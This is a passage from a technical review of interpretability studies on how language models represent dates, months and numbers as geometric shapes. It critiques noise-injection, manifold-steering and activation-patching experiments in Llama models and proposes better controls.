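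For division, however, the polynomial ties with the helix, and nine principal components beat both. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the network uses the helix for addition and that other tasks may use additional structure.

### Noise in the date subspace

Tiblias and colleagues tested whether the model uses a low-dimensional subspace of its activations. They fitted a projection onto the subspace using half of the data, then added random Gaussian noise to the activations within it and measured accuracy on the task. They did this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for dates, seasons and phases of the day, the three combinations of model and task with the highest accuracy. They added the noise in the first layer, at the last token of the date or time.

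Accuracy fell steadily as noise in the subspace increased, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise had no detectable effect in a random subspace with fewer than about 100 dimensions, while noise in the full space was much more destructive. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the subspaces they found are critical for understanding time, and that models actively use the shapes in them.

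The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow. Two networks could both represent dates as points on a ring, with one comparing dates by their angles and the other treating the 365 points as unrelated entries in a lookup table. Noise in the plane of the ring would make both networks confuse dates, though only the first network uses the circle. Noise would have the same effect if the dates lay on a line or were scattered randomly in that plane.

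Two random dimensions out of 3,072 contain hardly any information about dates, so the random subspaces only show that the damage depends on where the noise is added. A better control would be a subspace that identifies the dates equally well but has a different shape.

Another difficulty is that Tiblias and colleagues added the noise to the date itself in the first layer, while the winning shapes in the main comparison came from the end of the prompt. They chose that layer because noise in later layers had weaker effects, and they suggest that the network can rebuild the shape from other tokens once the information has spread. The experiment therefore shows that damaging the input damages the later ring, which would happen whether or not the network needs the ring to answer.

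Their other argument is that tasks with better-fitting shapes had higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (p = 0.017). This pattern appeared only in the three models that performed above chance, all from the Llama family. Fit scores are also far higher for tasks with two or four labels than for tasks with 365, so easy labels could explain some of the correlation.

### Moving activations along a curve

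If a network uses a curve, moving an activation along it should change the output smoothly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

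Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal outputs. They also ran the test in reverse, by searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs and checking how closely they followed the curve:

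| Task | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along the straight line | Match of the reverse search with the curve (R²) | Match of a straight line with the curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight line was at a disadvantage, though, because steps along it replaced the entire activation with an average, while steps along the curve changed only 64 dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the extra deviation may therefore come from erasing everything else about the prompt. A fair comparison would move along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions.

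The curve also passes exactly through the average activation for every answer, so a route from Monday to Thursday passes through the typical activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and it is not surprising that the model then outputs those days. A path of straight segments joining neighbouring days would have the same advantage. On a ring of radius 1, the midpoint of the direct line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, but the segmented path never comes closer than 0.90. Without the segmented path as a control, the experiment supports visiting the days in order but cannot show that the path between them must be curved. This matters particularly for weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found the gaps between them essentially empty.

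The reverse search is better evidence because it optimised only the outputs and still found activations near the curve. The match is far from perfect, especially for ages, and the search was limited to 32 of the same 64 dimensions.

Steering tests are easier to interpret when the values between the endpoints are meaningful. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution, and activations for different means formed a curve. The researchers then moved activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. At a mean of 500, the straight route made the predicted distribution much too wide, even though only the mean was supposed to change. The route along a fitted curve kept the distribution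 much closer to the right width.

### A circle that appears after the calculation

Controlling the output through a curve does not show that the network calculates with it. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the answer would already be complete, and they leave manipulating intermediate steps to future work. Feucht and colleagues examined those steps in the same model. At the end of the prompt, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, but the model had already combined the month and the number at layer 18.

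Feucht and colleagues' main test checks whether the model answers questions about months by rotating around a circle or by ordinary addition. With rotation, sums of 3 and 15 land on the same point, March, whereas with addition they remain different numbers. The researchers took the part of the activation that holds the answer to a month question and patched it into plain addition problems. The model then output the full sum, such as 14 (8 + 6) for six months after August, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Questions with the same final month but different sums produced different numbers, and the patch never made the model more likely to name a month.

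In the other direction, patching the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. Even when the model got a month question wrong, patching often revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.
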